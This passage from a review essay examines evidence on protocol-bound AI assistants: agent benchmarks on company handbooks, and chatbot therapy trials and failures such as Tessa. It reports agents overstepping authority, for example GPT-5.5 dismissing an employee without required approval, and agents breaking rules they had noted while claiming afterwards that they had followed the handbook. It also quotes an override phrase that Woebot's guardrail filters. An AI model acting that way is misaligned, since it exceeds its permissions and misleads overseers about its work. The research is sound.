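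Kuhlmeier and colleagues suggest improving the chatbot by adding more detailed rules. For example, if someone proposes food as a reward, the chatbot should also explore an alternative. But each new rule makes the instructions longer, and long instructions led Menzel and colleagues to show their model one phase at a time. With that approach, a rule about rewards could appear in the phase where the user chooses one.

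### Agents that have to follow company rules

The largest tests of whether models follow written procedures come from business. They involve agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email, calendars and customer records. Software can check the records afterwards, so these tests depend less on raters' opinions than therapy studies do.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in invented companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The 65 tasks were routine, such as handling the day's email according to the handbook. Software checked each attempt against about 13 requirements, including that the agent had done nothing the handbook forbade, and the attempt passed only if it met them all. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2 per cent of the time in July 2026. No model had passed more than 25 per cent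 in June, so these figures are probably already out of date.

When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed requirement, the leading models' scores roughly doubled. The missed requirement was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could do, which makes the higher scores less reassuring. In one task, a vice-president ordered the immediate dismissal of an employee, although under the handbook only two other named people could authorise it. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one, it searched for the written authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead. In nearly every failed attempt, the agent finished by reporting that it had followed the handbook.

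Agents can also respect every prohibition and still fail the task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a set of customer service and sales tasks from the software company Salesforce, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 165 tasks that prohibited certain actions or changes. The agents completed the task without breaking a prohibition in 66.8 per cent of attempts. In 24.4 per cent they broke none but still failed, for example by skipping a required step, and in the remaining 8.8 per cent they broke at least one.

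That result should be interpreted with some care, because many of the agents that broke no prohibition still hadn't followed the procedure. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action only because it did nothing or never had access to the necessary tool.

Estimates of how often agents succeed while breaking the rules depend heavily on what counts as a breach. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a fairly low figure. Its 11 models attempted 201 office tasks and reached the goal 89.2 per cent of the time, but 12.8 per cent of those successes included an unauthorised change. On tasks with unambiguous instructions, that share was 4.1 per cent.

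Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) report much higher figures in *Beyond Task Completion*. They re-examined conversations in which GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 acted as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Of the conversations that a standard benchmark had marked as successes, 27 to 78 per cent contained a violation. Cao and colleagues counted what the agent said as well as what it did, so misstating the refund policy was a violation even if the customer got the right refund. They used GPT-5 to find most of the violations, including those in its own conversations.

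Some breaches are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate flights. It broke a rule against giving opinions by telling the customer that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", and broke another by sending messages and taking actions at the same time. It also never checked that the cancellations had gone through, the only one of these lapses likely to matter to a customer. The percentage of runs with violations is a poor measure of harm unless someone has graded how serious the violations were.

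### Knowing the rule and breaking it

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents break a rule, it is rarely because they missed it in a long document. In its 97 scenarios, an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures before a payment. The right response was to complete part of the work, stop and report back. In one version the user stated the rule in the request, and in another the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to.

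Across 12 openly available models, agents broke 4.7 per cent of the rules stated by the user and 32.2 per cent of those in documents. When Lee and colleagues told the agents to keep going until the work was done, and sent them back whenever they stopped early, the figures rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. The agents had nearly always opened the relevant section first. In a sample of document-rule violations under this pressure, 89 per cent of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before breaking it. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason.

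The gap between 4.7 and 32.2 per cent may be partly because the document rules were harder to apply. When the user stated the rule, the request also said which items it covered, whereas agents relying on the document had to work that out from their tools. The models also differed sharply. Six broke 50 to 66 per cent of document rules even without the added pressure, while the other six broke 0.5 to 6.2 per cent. A developer who picked one of the better models would see far fewer broken rules.

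Still, these results suggest that a rule is safer in an assistant's direct instructions than in a document it has to look up. For the few rules that matter most, even direct instructions may be too weak. Panavas and colleagues recommend software outside the model that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. An assistant could then converse quite freely but could not, for example, waive the second signature on a payment. This works well for actions that software can recognise, but bad advice is much harder to filter.

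### Training on rules or on reasons

The methods above leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model, by rewarding the behaviour they want or by having it learn from examples and explanations. Training is the loosest method because nothing checks each reply against a protocol, but it is the only one that could help in every situation, including those nobody planned for.

Whether an assistant keeps to its protocol depends on what it learns in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model on cases similar to those in a test of its behaviour improved its score on that test, but it did no better in separate audits. Training that dealt with the reasons for good behaviour carried over better to new situations. For example, a model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas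 almost stopped misbehaving on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, also helped.

This makes sense if rules and reasons fail in different cases. A rule covers the cases its writers thought of, but a model that has learned why the rule exists can use that reason in a new case. A model that understood why an eating disorder programme sets small goals would have good reason not to praise "Don't eat". The results of *Unfinished-Bench* also suggest that more practice at reciting rules would achieve little, because most of the agents that broke a rule had just written it down. They needed to recognise that the missing signature mattered more than finishing the task.

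However, the experiments on Claude concerned its general ethical conduct, and we would have to assume that reasons would also help a model carry out a treatment manual. The failure of the narrower training is a more useful warning for anyone assessing a protocol-bound assistant. If the developer trained the assistant on cases like those in the adherence test, a high score may not predict how it behaves in other cases.

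Developers can also train for competence rather than adherence to a protocol. In studies of human therapists, competence predicts outcomes better than adherence does. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) had models counsel the same simulated clients, compared their replies in pairs on qualities such as empathy and crisis handling, and rewarded a model for replies like the winning ones. The trained model beat its earlier version by 62 to 25. But a model can also win such comparisons by learning which replies the judge favors, and simulated clients can't get better or worse.

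## Do protocol-bound assistants help people more than freer ones?

Randomised trials have not yet shown that people improve more with a protocol-bound assistant than with a freer one. The trials that compare the two directly are too small to rule out an important difference in either direction. Larger trials tend to compare a protocol-bound assistant with a workbook or a waiting list, so they don't test whether the protocol itself helps. Most trials of therapy manuals have the same limitation.

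### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups. One group of 44 used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, a brief treatment that helps people define a goal and find a small step towards it. Another 60 people used ordinary ChatGPT, and the remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires. The researchers asked both chatbot groups to have three conversations a week for three weeks.

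ChatMind's replies come from a language model instructed to move each session from the person's problem and expectations to a solution or a next step. The app also scans messages for mentions of self-harm or suicide and directs those users to helplines. The ChatGPT group used ChatGPT with its built-in safeguards but no therapeutic protocol. The researchers told these participants to talk for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot, so their conversations may have been more focused than the ones people have on their own.

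The table gives the differences in improvement as *d*. Negative figures are better on the first three measures, and positive figures are better for well-being.

| Measure | ChatMind v. no chatbot | ChatGPT v. no chatbot | ChatMind v. ChatGPT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
| Depression severity and impairment | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
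| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Both chatbots reliably reduced depressive symptoms compared with no chatbot, but none of the other differences was statistically reliable. The reductions were 2.7 points for ChatMind and 2.5 for ChatGPT on a 27-point scale, both below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change that matters to patients.

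The researchers suggest that ChatMind's structure may have contributed to its slightly better results for depression. But chance alone could explain differences this small, and the difference for depression reversed when they analysed only people who completed the programme.

In the ChatMind group, 39 per cent of users completed all nine sessions, against 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues think the fixed format and the promotional code needed to open the app may have put people off. But the app's own records showed who had started enough ChatMind sessions, whereas ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done theirs. Some of the gap could therefore come from ChatGPT users reporting sessions they never did.

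### What a trial of this size can detect

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of getting a statistically reliable result if a real difference exists. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest difference they can detect that often is roughly

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

With groups of 44 and 60 people, the smallest difference the trial was likely to detect was 0.56 standard deviations. That is larger than the benefit of either chatbot over no chatbot, so the protocol would have had to more than double ChatGPT's effect for the trial to be likely to detect the difference. The calculation ignores dropout, which raises this threshold, and adjustment for people's starting scores, which can lower it. Only 92 of the 147 people filled in the final questionnaire.

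The confidence interval runs from a 2.6-point advantage for ChatMind on the depression scale to a 2.2-point advantage for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own benefit was about 2.5 points, so the data are compatible with the protocol either doubling that benefit or removing nearly all of it.

Kuta and colleagues call the trial a pilot and say that detecting small effects was not a priority. When planning it, they assumed a very large effect (*d* = 1.24), taken from a study of human therapists. Detecting a difference of 0.2, which could still be worthwhile for something so cheap, would take about 390 people in each group.

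The results are also hard to apply to patients using current assistants. The trial ended in early 2025, and the ChatGPT group used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Newer models may need a therapeutic protocol less, but they may also follow one better. Volunteers did not need to have symptoms, and the researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. They recruited partly through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company and offered only access to ChatMind as a reward, so the sample probably overrepresented people who already liked such apps.

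The paper reports no adverse events, but it describes no regular way of asking about them and doesn't give the number of people who got worse. The trial therefore provides little evidence about harm in any of the three groups.

### The same chatbot with and without a protocol

ChatMind and ChatGPT differed in much more than the protocol, including the app people had to use. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, kept more constant. They gave 45 Chinese university students a month of training in mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have trouble managing strong emotions. Every student had the same videos, texts and exercises. One group had only these, a second could also talk to a general-purpose chatbot, and a third could talk to the same chatbot with extra instructions and a collection of approved material. This version picked a relevant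 skill, asked about the student's situation, made up a scenario to practise on, and gave feedback.

After a month, neither mindfulness nor difficulty managing emotions differed reliably between the groups. Students with the general chatbot improved most on average on both measures, but the comparison of the two chatbots included only 27 students. By the formula above, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of most therapies compared with no treatment.

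Students using the protocol-bound version met the target of four practice sessions in 71 per cent of weeks, compared with 42 per cent for the general chatbot and 53 per cent for the materials alone. This is the opposite of what happened with ChatMind. The difference may have little to do with the protocol, because the protocol-bound version also had achievements and progress markers, which its students said in interviews motivated them to keep going.

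Ye and colleagues found only one reliable difference between the chatbots: the students' language became more positive from the first message of a session to the last by 4.3 points on a 10-point scale with the protocol-bound version, compared with 1.6 points with the freer one. The students' own ratings of their mood did not differ reliably. A session that begins by asking about a difficult situation and ends with feedback on an exercise could well produce this pattern even if nobody feels any better, and Ye and colleagues warn against treating the language score as a measure of emotion.

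The study excluded students with any suicidal thoughts or with moderately severe depression, and none of its measures counted students who got worse.

In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) varied the strictness of the protocol more directly. For eight days, 66 Farsi speakers each used one of three GPT-4o chatbots. In the first, a program took people through 12 stages of a self-help therapy in which adults learn to comfort their childhood selves. The second had the same instructions in a single prompt, with no program to enforce the order. The third had no therapeutic protocol.

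People rated the staged chatbot the most natural, at 3.96 out of 5, against 3.04 for the single prompt and 3.21 for the chatbot without a protocol. This is encouraging because stages can make conversations stilted, as they did in the simulations by Wasenmüller and colleagues, where the stricter version sometimes repeated questions. But the ratings could also be explained by the staged chatbot's long-term memory, which the others lacked, or by its much shorter messages, which averaged 230 characters against 635 for the chatbot without a protocol. Trust, empathy and satisfaction did not differ reliably between the chatbots.

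Elahimanesh and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt better or worse after the eight days. People might keep coming back to a more natural conversation without benefiting from it.

### Letting a model write inside a script

The other way to study constraint is to start with a scripted assistant and loosen it. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial of this kind with Woebot, a chatbot that guides people through CBT exercises. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 79 adults to a scripted version and 81 to a version in which a language model wrote some of the text. All the researchers worked for the company that makes Woebot.

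The generative version still followed Woebot's exercises, such as questioning a negative thought or listing things to be grateful for. The team also surrounded the model with guardrails, which are rules and checks on what reaches it and what it can send:

1. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks each message for a clear intention to harm oneself or someone else, or a recent attempt. If it detects one, the message never reaches the language model, and the user can open a list of helplines.
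2. Another classifier checks whether the message is on topic. The program steers gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" back to the exercise.
3. The model writes a reply under standing rules. For example, it must not diagnose, give medical advice or repeat a user's offensive language, and if it can't answer, it must apologise and ask again.
4. A filter from the model's supplier screens both the prompt and the reply for harmful content, including content about self-harm.
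5. The program checks the reply's format and searches it for banned words before the user sees it.

Users of the two versions were about equally satisfied (23.5 and 24 on a scale that runs to 32) and felt an equally strong bond with Woebot (3.9 out of 5 in both groups). The main difference was in how often users agreed, when asked, that Woebot had summed up their problem correctly. They agreed 98 per cent of the time with the generative version and 69 per cent with the scripted version.

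The large gap shows a real weakness of scripts, which have to fit each problem into a category chosen beforehand. But 98 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can often get users to agree by rewording what they just said. In the paper's example, the user mentions a stressful day and feeling depressed, and Woebot replies that the stress seems to have left them feeling down. Campellone and colleagues did not measure depression or anxiety as outcomes, so we can't tell whether being better understood helped anyone.

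Two people reviewed each of the 2,207 model-written replies and found none that broke the rules on advice, diagnosis, offensive language or staying on topic. They marked four replies as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had written in Spanish. The fourth, to a user who had said only that they were hungover, suggested that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". That reply broke none of the rules, so following them didn't guarantee a sensible reply.

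The trial supports letting a model write within tight limits, at least for a short programme. Because both versions of Woebot were protocol-bound, it can't show what would happen without those limits. It also can't show which of the five guardrails mattered, as Campellone and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest removing them one at a time in a later study.

### How much safety can 81 people show?

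The Woebot team recorded no serious adverse events. Even if none of the 81 people came to serious harm during the two weeks of use, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent. At that rate, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 81 people avoided serious harm.

Among a million users, that would be 37,000 people. The true rate is probably far lower, but this trial doesn't show that. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take a trial of about 3,000 people in which none had a serious event.

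The 81 people are a better basis for the rule of three than the 2,207 replies, because the replies are not independent. Each person received about 27 of them on average, in conversations about the same few problems. Treating the replies as independent would limit the rate of rule-breaking replies to 0.14 per cent, or about one in 740. But suppose that 2 per cent of users write about something that reliably makes the model break its rules. There is about a one in five chance that a sample of 81 people would include none of them, and the reviewers would then have found all 2,207 replies acceptable.

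The trial also excluded the people most likely to be harmed, those who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intention to act on them or who had attempted suicide in the past year. The first classifier flagged at least one message from at least 17 of the 81 users of the generative version, and none of those messages reached the language model. Keeping those messages from the model is probably sensible, but it means that the clean record contains no evidence about how the model would have answered them.

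### Approved exercises in an app or a workbook

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression were randomly assigned to six weeks with either an app, Limbic Care, or a digital workbook. Both contained the same approved CBT lessons and exercises on worry, low mood or sleep. The workbook presented them as text with boxes to fill in, while the app's chatbot talked people through them. The app also offered open-ended conversation for emotional support.

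Limbic Care constrains its model in a similar way to Woebot. Classifiers check what the user writes, and if they detect a crisis, the app directs the user to crisis support. When someone asks for therapeutic information, the app retrieves approved text instead of letting the model answer from its training. It also checks the model's replies before sending them.

People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long in it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.25 under ideal conditions, so the chatbot probably did not add a large benefit to the approved exercises, though it may have added a small one. The workbook group started slightly more anxious and depressed, which may have given them a little more room to improve.

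McFadyen and colleagues planned to test whether the app was no worse than the workbook, but they analysed the trial as a test of whether it was better, which can't establish that the two work equally well. All the researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the app.

In a trial with more than ten times as many people as the one by Ye and colleagues, people spent extra time in the app but got no detectable extra benefit. That is a reason for caution about the trial by Ye and colleagues, in which students practised more often with the protocol-bound chatbot.

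Within the app, anxiety fell more among people who chose guided sessions, which lead them through a problem and recommend a suitable exercise. This result favours structure, but because people chose the sessions themselves, they may have been more motivated or well enough to take on more. The finding is a reason to run a trial that randomly assigns people to guided sessions or open-ended conversation.

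This trial also monitored harm better than most. Researchers asked participants every week about new physical or mental health problems and found no difference between the groups. But they had excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, so this finding, too, doesn't cover the users of most concern.

### Trials with no rival assistant

Many trials compare a chatbot with nothing, which is the realistic alternative for some people. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) cites an estimate of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, on average, for every available provider in the United States. But if people improve in such a trial, the cause may be the protocol, or it may just be that they put their troubles into words and got a kind reply.

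The trial of *overit*, the staged breakup chatbot, has this problem. Menzel and colleagues found an advantage of 0.70 standard deviations after a week, but it had shrunk to 0.26 about a month later. By then, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among people who had used the chatbot and by 7.3 points among those who had not. The advantage shrank mostly because the control group caught up. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. This seems plausible, and a faster recovery would still be worth something to the people concerned.

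Menzel and colleagues also tried to find out why the chatbot worked. Right after the session, 62 per cent of its users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19 per cent of people who had only filled in surveys. Statistically, insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. This fits the protocol's aim of changing beliefs. But a sympathetic conversation with no protocol might produce insights too, and the trial didn't test one. They call for a comparison with a supportive chatbot that leaves out the belief-challenging steps.

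Other features of the trial may have exaggerated the benefit. The app showed chatbot users a "breakup recovery score" that the control group did not see, and about a third of the participants did not complete the one-week follow-up. The researchers also did not report how many people got worse, as opposed to staying the same. Some users found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, and that number would help show whether the discomfort harmed them.

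Therabot is much less tightly bound. Experts fine-tuned this generative chatbot for therapy, so its limits come mainly from training. In a 2025 trial, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). The participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

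Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot's users had average reductions of 51 per cent in symptoms of depression, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in concerns related to eating disorders. These results are promising in people with real clinical problems, but the percentages include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. In the *overit* trial, the control group's improvement over a week was 40 per cent as large as the chatbot group's. The Therabot figures also don't include a count of people who got worse. The Therabot researchers warn that generative chatbots can be dangerous in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

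We can't conclude from this that loose limits work better than tight ones. The *overit* trial tested the effect of a single conversation on people upset about a breakup, while Therabot's users had more serious problems and used it for weeks. Differences between the participants alone could explain half of the gap between two such results.

*Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fully scripted chatbots on topics such as stress and loneliness. Clinical psychologists helped write every reply, and users could answer only by choosing from a list. Among 285 people in Hong Kong, those who used the chatbots had slightly fewer depressive symptoms after ten days than people on a waiting list (*d* = −0.26). By the later follow-up, the groups no longer differed reliably. The researchers invited participants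 to report any discomfort or adverse event. This may miss harms that asking everyone at set times would catch, since people who are doing badly may just stop using the chatbot.

The benefits of chatbots are often short-lived. Tong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 trials in which improvements in depression and anxiety after eight weeks had disappeared three months later. If the main advantage of a good protocol is that it teaches skills people keep using, a trial that stops after two or three weeks could therefore miss it.

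### Why the meta-analyses do not settle it

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of scripted and generative chatbots. In its results, a positive *g* means symptoms improved more with the chatbot than in the comparison group.

| Symptoms | Type of chatbot | Studies | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
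|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Scripted | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression | Generative | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety | Scripted | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety | Generative | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

The depression results don't establish whether scripted or generative chatbots work better. Only the scripted chatbots had a statistically reliable effect. The generative chatbots had a larger average effect, but it comes from only three studies, and its interval runs from serious harm to an enormous benefit. When Du and colleagues compared the two types statistically, they estimated that scripted chatbots did 0.095 worse, with an interval from 0.754 worse to 0.565 better. They describe the difference as not practically significant, but the interval includes differences that would matter a great deal.

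More studies would narrow the intervals, but the comparison would still be indirect because, as in the meta-analyses of therapy manuals, the pooled figures come from separate studies with different control groups. Three of the generative studies of anxiety compared the chatbot with human care, while fewer than three of the scripted ones did. The studies also differed in length, which may matter. Scripted chatbots had almost no effect on depression in studies shorter than four weeks (0.04) and a larger effect in studies of four to eight weeks (0.38). Any of these differences could make a generative chatbot look better or worse than a scripted one.

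The comparison also doesn't separate chatbots with a protocol from those without, since generative chatbots such as *overit* and ChatMind also follow a protocol. If such chatbots did better than scripted ones, that might mean a protocol works best when the model has some freedom in how to carry it out.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on generative chatbots alone. Across 14 randomised trials, the chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). The 95 per cent prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting would fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67. Some generative chatbots may therefore be very helpful and others harmful, and a clinic can't tell from the average which kind it has.

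The review can't show whether a protocol explains the difference, because Zhang and colleagues excluded trials whose control group also used a chatbot. They found that chatbots designed mainly for company and emotional support had larger effects than those designed for particular tasks, such as completing exercises. This is weak evidence against protocols if chatbots designed for company are usually freer. But this finding also compares separate trials, and a chatbot that offers company can have strict rules too.

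A different kind of evidence also seems to favour freer assistants. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a study in which general-purpose models outperformed dedicated therapy chatbots on 67 per cent of the measures of how well they corrected biased thinking. This is evidence that the general-purpose models were more competent, but it doesn't show that they led to better outcomes. The same paper cites an estimate that only 16 per cent of chatbot interventions based on language models have been rigorously tested to see whether they work.

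A larger version of Ye and colleagues' study could give a better answer. They compared the same chatbot with and without a therapeutic protocol and measured how people were doing a month later. If about 390 people in each group completed the study, instead of 13 or 14, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. They would also need to include the achievements and progress markers in both versions or neither, and to count the people who got worse.

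## What harm can an assistant do while following its protocol?

Trials of assistants provide little evidence about rare harms, so evidence about how a protocol can lead to harm comes mainly from older therapy trials, transcripts that clinicians have read closely, and one well-documented public failure. Harm can occur if the protocol is wrong, or if it is sound but unsuitable for the person using it. It can also occur if the assistant departs from the protocol without anyone noticing or follows it without skill, or if the person discloses something the protocol doesn't cover.

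### An approved treatment that did not work

Lilienfeld (2007), in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm*, provisionally listed potentially harmful therapies and argued that psychologists had until recently paid little attention to the problem. Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, re-examined more than 70 reports on the listed treatments, checking whether the reports had correct statistics and enough participants. They found evidence of harm from some treatments, but most of their measures were ambiguous. Only grief therapy showed promise of benefit.

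Psychological debriefing spread widely before anyone knew whether it worked. It aims to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a frightening event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on guard. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) traces the best-known version to Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter who designed it in the 1980s for groups of emergency workers. One to three days after the event, two trained leaders take the group through seven phases in a session of one to three hours. The members talk about what happened and how they reacted, and the leaders reassure them that such reactions are normal.

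*Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002) described a single session of debriefing as "standard clinical practice" after trauma, even though research findings conflicted. In *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 trials and found that debriefing did not prevent PTSD. In one trial, the odds of having PTSD a year later were 2.51 times as high with debriefing as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). If 10 per cent of people would otherwise have had PTSD, at that ratio debriefing would raise the figure to about 22 per cent. Across trials, symptoms six to thirteen months later were slightly worse with debriefing, by 0.26 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.50). Most of the trials were of poor quality, and the reviewers could not pool the data from six of the 15. They called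 for an end to compulsory debriefing.

The harm may take time to appear. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* notes that in a 2003 review of 11 debriefing trials, the trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to show negative effects. A chatbot trial that stops after two or three weeks could miss such harm.

Defenders of debriefing have reasonable objections to the two trials that found harm. Stileman and Jones report that people in the debriefing groups started with more severe injuries. Adjusting for this difference removed the effect in one trial and left it only marginally significant in the other. Some sessions lasted less than an hour, many leaders lacked training, and the participants were individual victims rather than teams who worked together.

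Stileman and Jones then pooled 17 controlled studies of trauma at work, the setting Mitchell had in mind. Symptoms were 0.11 standard deviations lower with debriefing, but the interval included zero (−0.28 to 0.07), and the difference was only 0.05 in the five randomised trials. Results were no better in studies that kept to a seven-phase model, though independent raters checked adherence in only three of the studies. Single-session debriefing showed a small benefit (−0.19, interval −0.37 to −0.02), but that result depends on leaving out three studies, and most of the remaining ones were not randomised.

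The evidence that debriefing fails to prevent PTSD is therefore much stronger than the evidence that debriefing causes it. NICE tells services in England not to offer debriefing. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bandelow, 2026) summarises an international guideline that strongly recommends against debriefing and warns that it may worsen symptoms. Debriefing was ineffective even though it had a written procedure, trained leaders and a plausible theory.

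A developer could make the same mistake with an assistant, and the bad instruction would then affect every user. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, randomly assigned 380 adults to talk to one of two versions of GPT-5.5 about something that had upset them. One version was told to help people reinterpret the event and choose a step they could take. The other was told to soothe them repeatedly, emphasise that it would remain available, and encourage them to come back.

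Both versions reduced distress by about the same amount. But when people later faced a second upsetting situation without AI, those from the reassurance group calmed themselves 0.28 points less on a seven-point scale. They also rated their need for the assistant 1.01 points higher. This second result is unsurprising, since the assistant had encouraged them to return. A three-turn conversation also can't establish lasting dependence. Still, a developer who measured only how people felt right after the conversation would have had no reason to reject either version.

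### Ordinary advice for the wrong person

Debriefing was designed for teams of emergency workers but spread to people with burns and women who had just given birth, which may have caused some of the harm. A more recent case is Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss advice in 2023.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that designed Tessa, told Michigan Public that they had limited it to prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that Tessa had been on the association's website since February 2022. That year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added the feature that could write new answers.

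Besides recommending the calorie deficit described earlier, Tessa advised Sharon Maxwell to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, it also suggested weekly weighing, measuring body fat with skinfold calipers and tracking calories. The chatbot warned against losing weight too quickly and recommended professional advice, so its answers resembled those on many general health websites. Maxwell said the advice might sound benign to most people but that a focus on losing weight fuels an eating disorder.

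The National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots. TechTarget quotes the association's statement that the chatbot may have given information that was "harmful and unrelated to the program". TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes the association's chief executive, Liz Thompson, as saying the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming", and reports that the association blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's account of the conversation, which began with a question about how Tessa supported people with eating disorders.

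### Did the script fail, or did Tessa leave it?

Tessa's bad replies did not all have the same cause, and the difference matters for judging whether a stricter protocol would have helped.

| Tessa's reply | Where it came from | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a user who set the goal "Don't eat" | The prewritten script | The script |
| "Keep on recognising your great qualities!", to a user who had listed reasons for hating themselves | Probably the prewritten script | The script |
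| Advice in October 2022 to eat fruit instead of "unhealthy" crisps | The script, according to Cass, but a leader of the design team denies writing it | Disputed |
| Weight-loss advice in May 2023 | The added generative feature | Control over changes to the chatbot |

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because its software included a proprietary AI algorithm, and treats inappropriate replies like the "great qualities" one as evidence. This argument seems mistaken. The algorithm may only have chosen among prewritten replies, and a script that ignores what the user wrote would produce this kind of failure.

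The weight-loss advice is evidence for enforcing a protocol, since the tested version could not have written it. But enforcement would not have prevented the praise for "Don't eat", because that praise was in the script.

The departure also went uncorrected for some time. Seven months before the withdrawal, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, complained about the snack advice, and Tessa's operators quickly removed it. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, says the association reported another unsuitable reply early in 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, the association had seen output from a feature it says nobody told it about.

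It is hard to say how much harm the advice did. The people who publicised it were professionals trying out the chatbot, including Maxwell, a consultant in the field, and the psychologist Alexis Conason, who got similar weight-loss language. According to Gizmodo, Maxwell pointed out that outsiders can't tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users received such advice.

### Following the steps without skill

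*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines language models instructed to act as CBT counsellors. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors refined the instructions and tested them on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to what real clients had said to human counsellors.

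The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation from these reviews. One was rigid adherence, which they describe as "high treatment fidelity but low clinical flexibility". For example, a model repeatedly labelled quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, one of the standard thinking errors in CBT. In another session, a client who had broken family rules was sad to see how much this hurt their mother. The model replied that the client's worth did not depend on how someone else had behaved, a common message in therapy that had nothing to do with the client's problem. The psychologists also objected to long replies that explained what was wrong and how to fix it, which made one session feel like a lecture.

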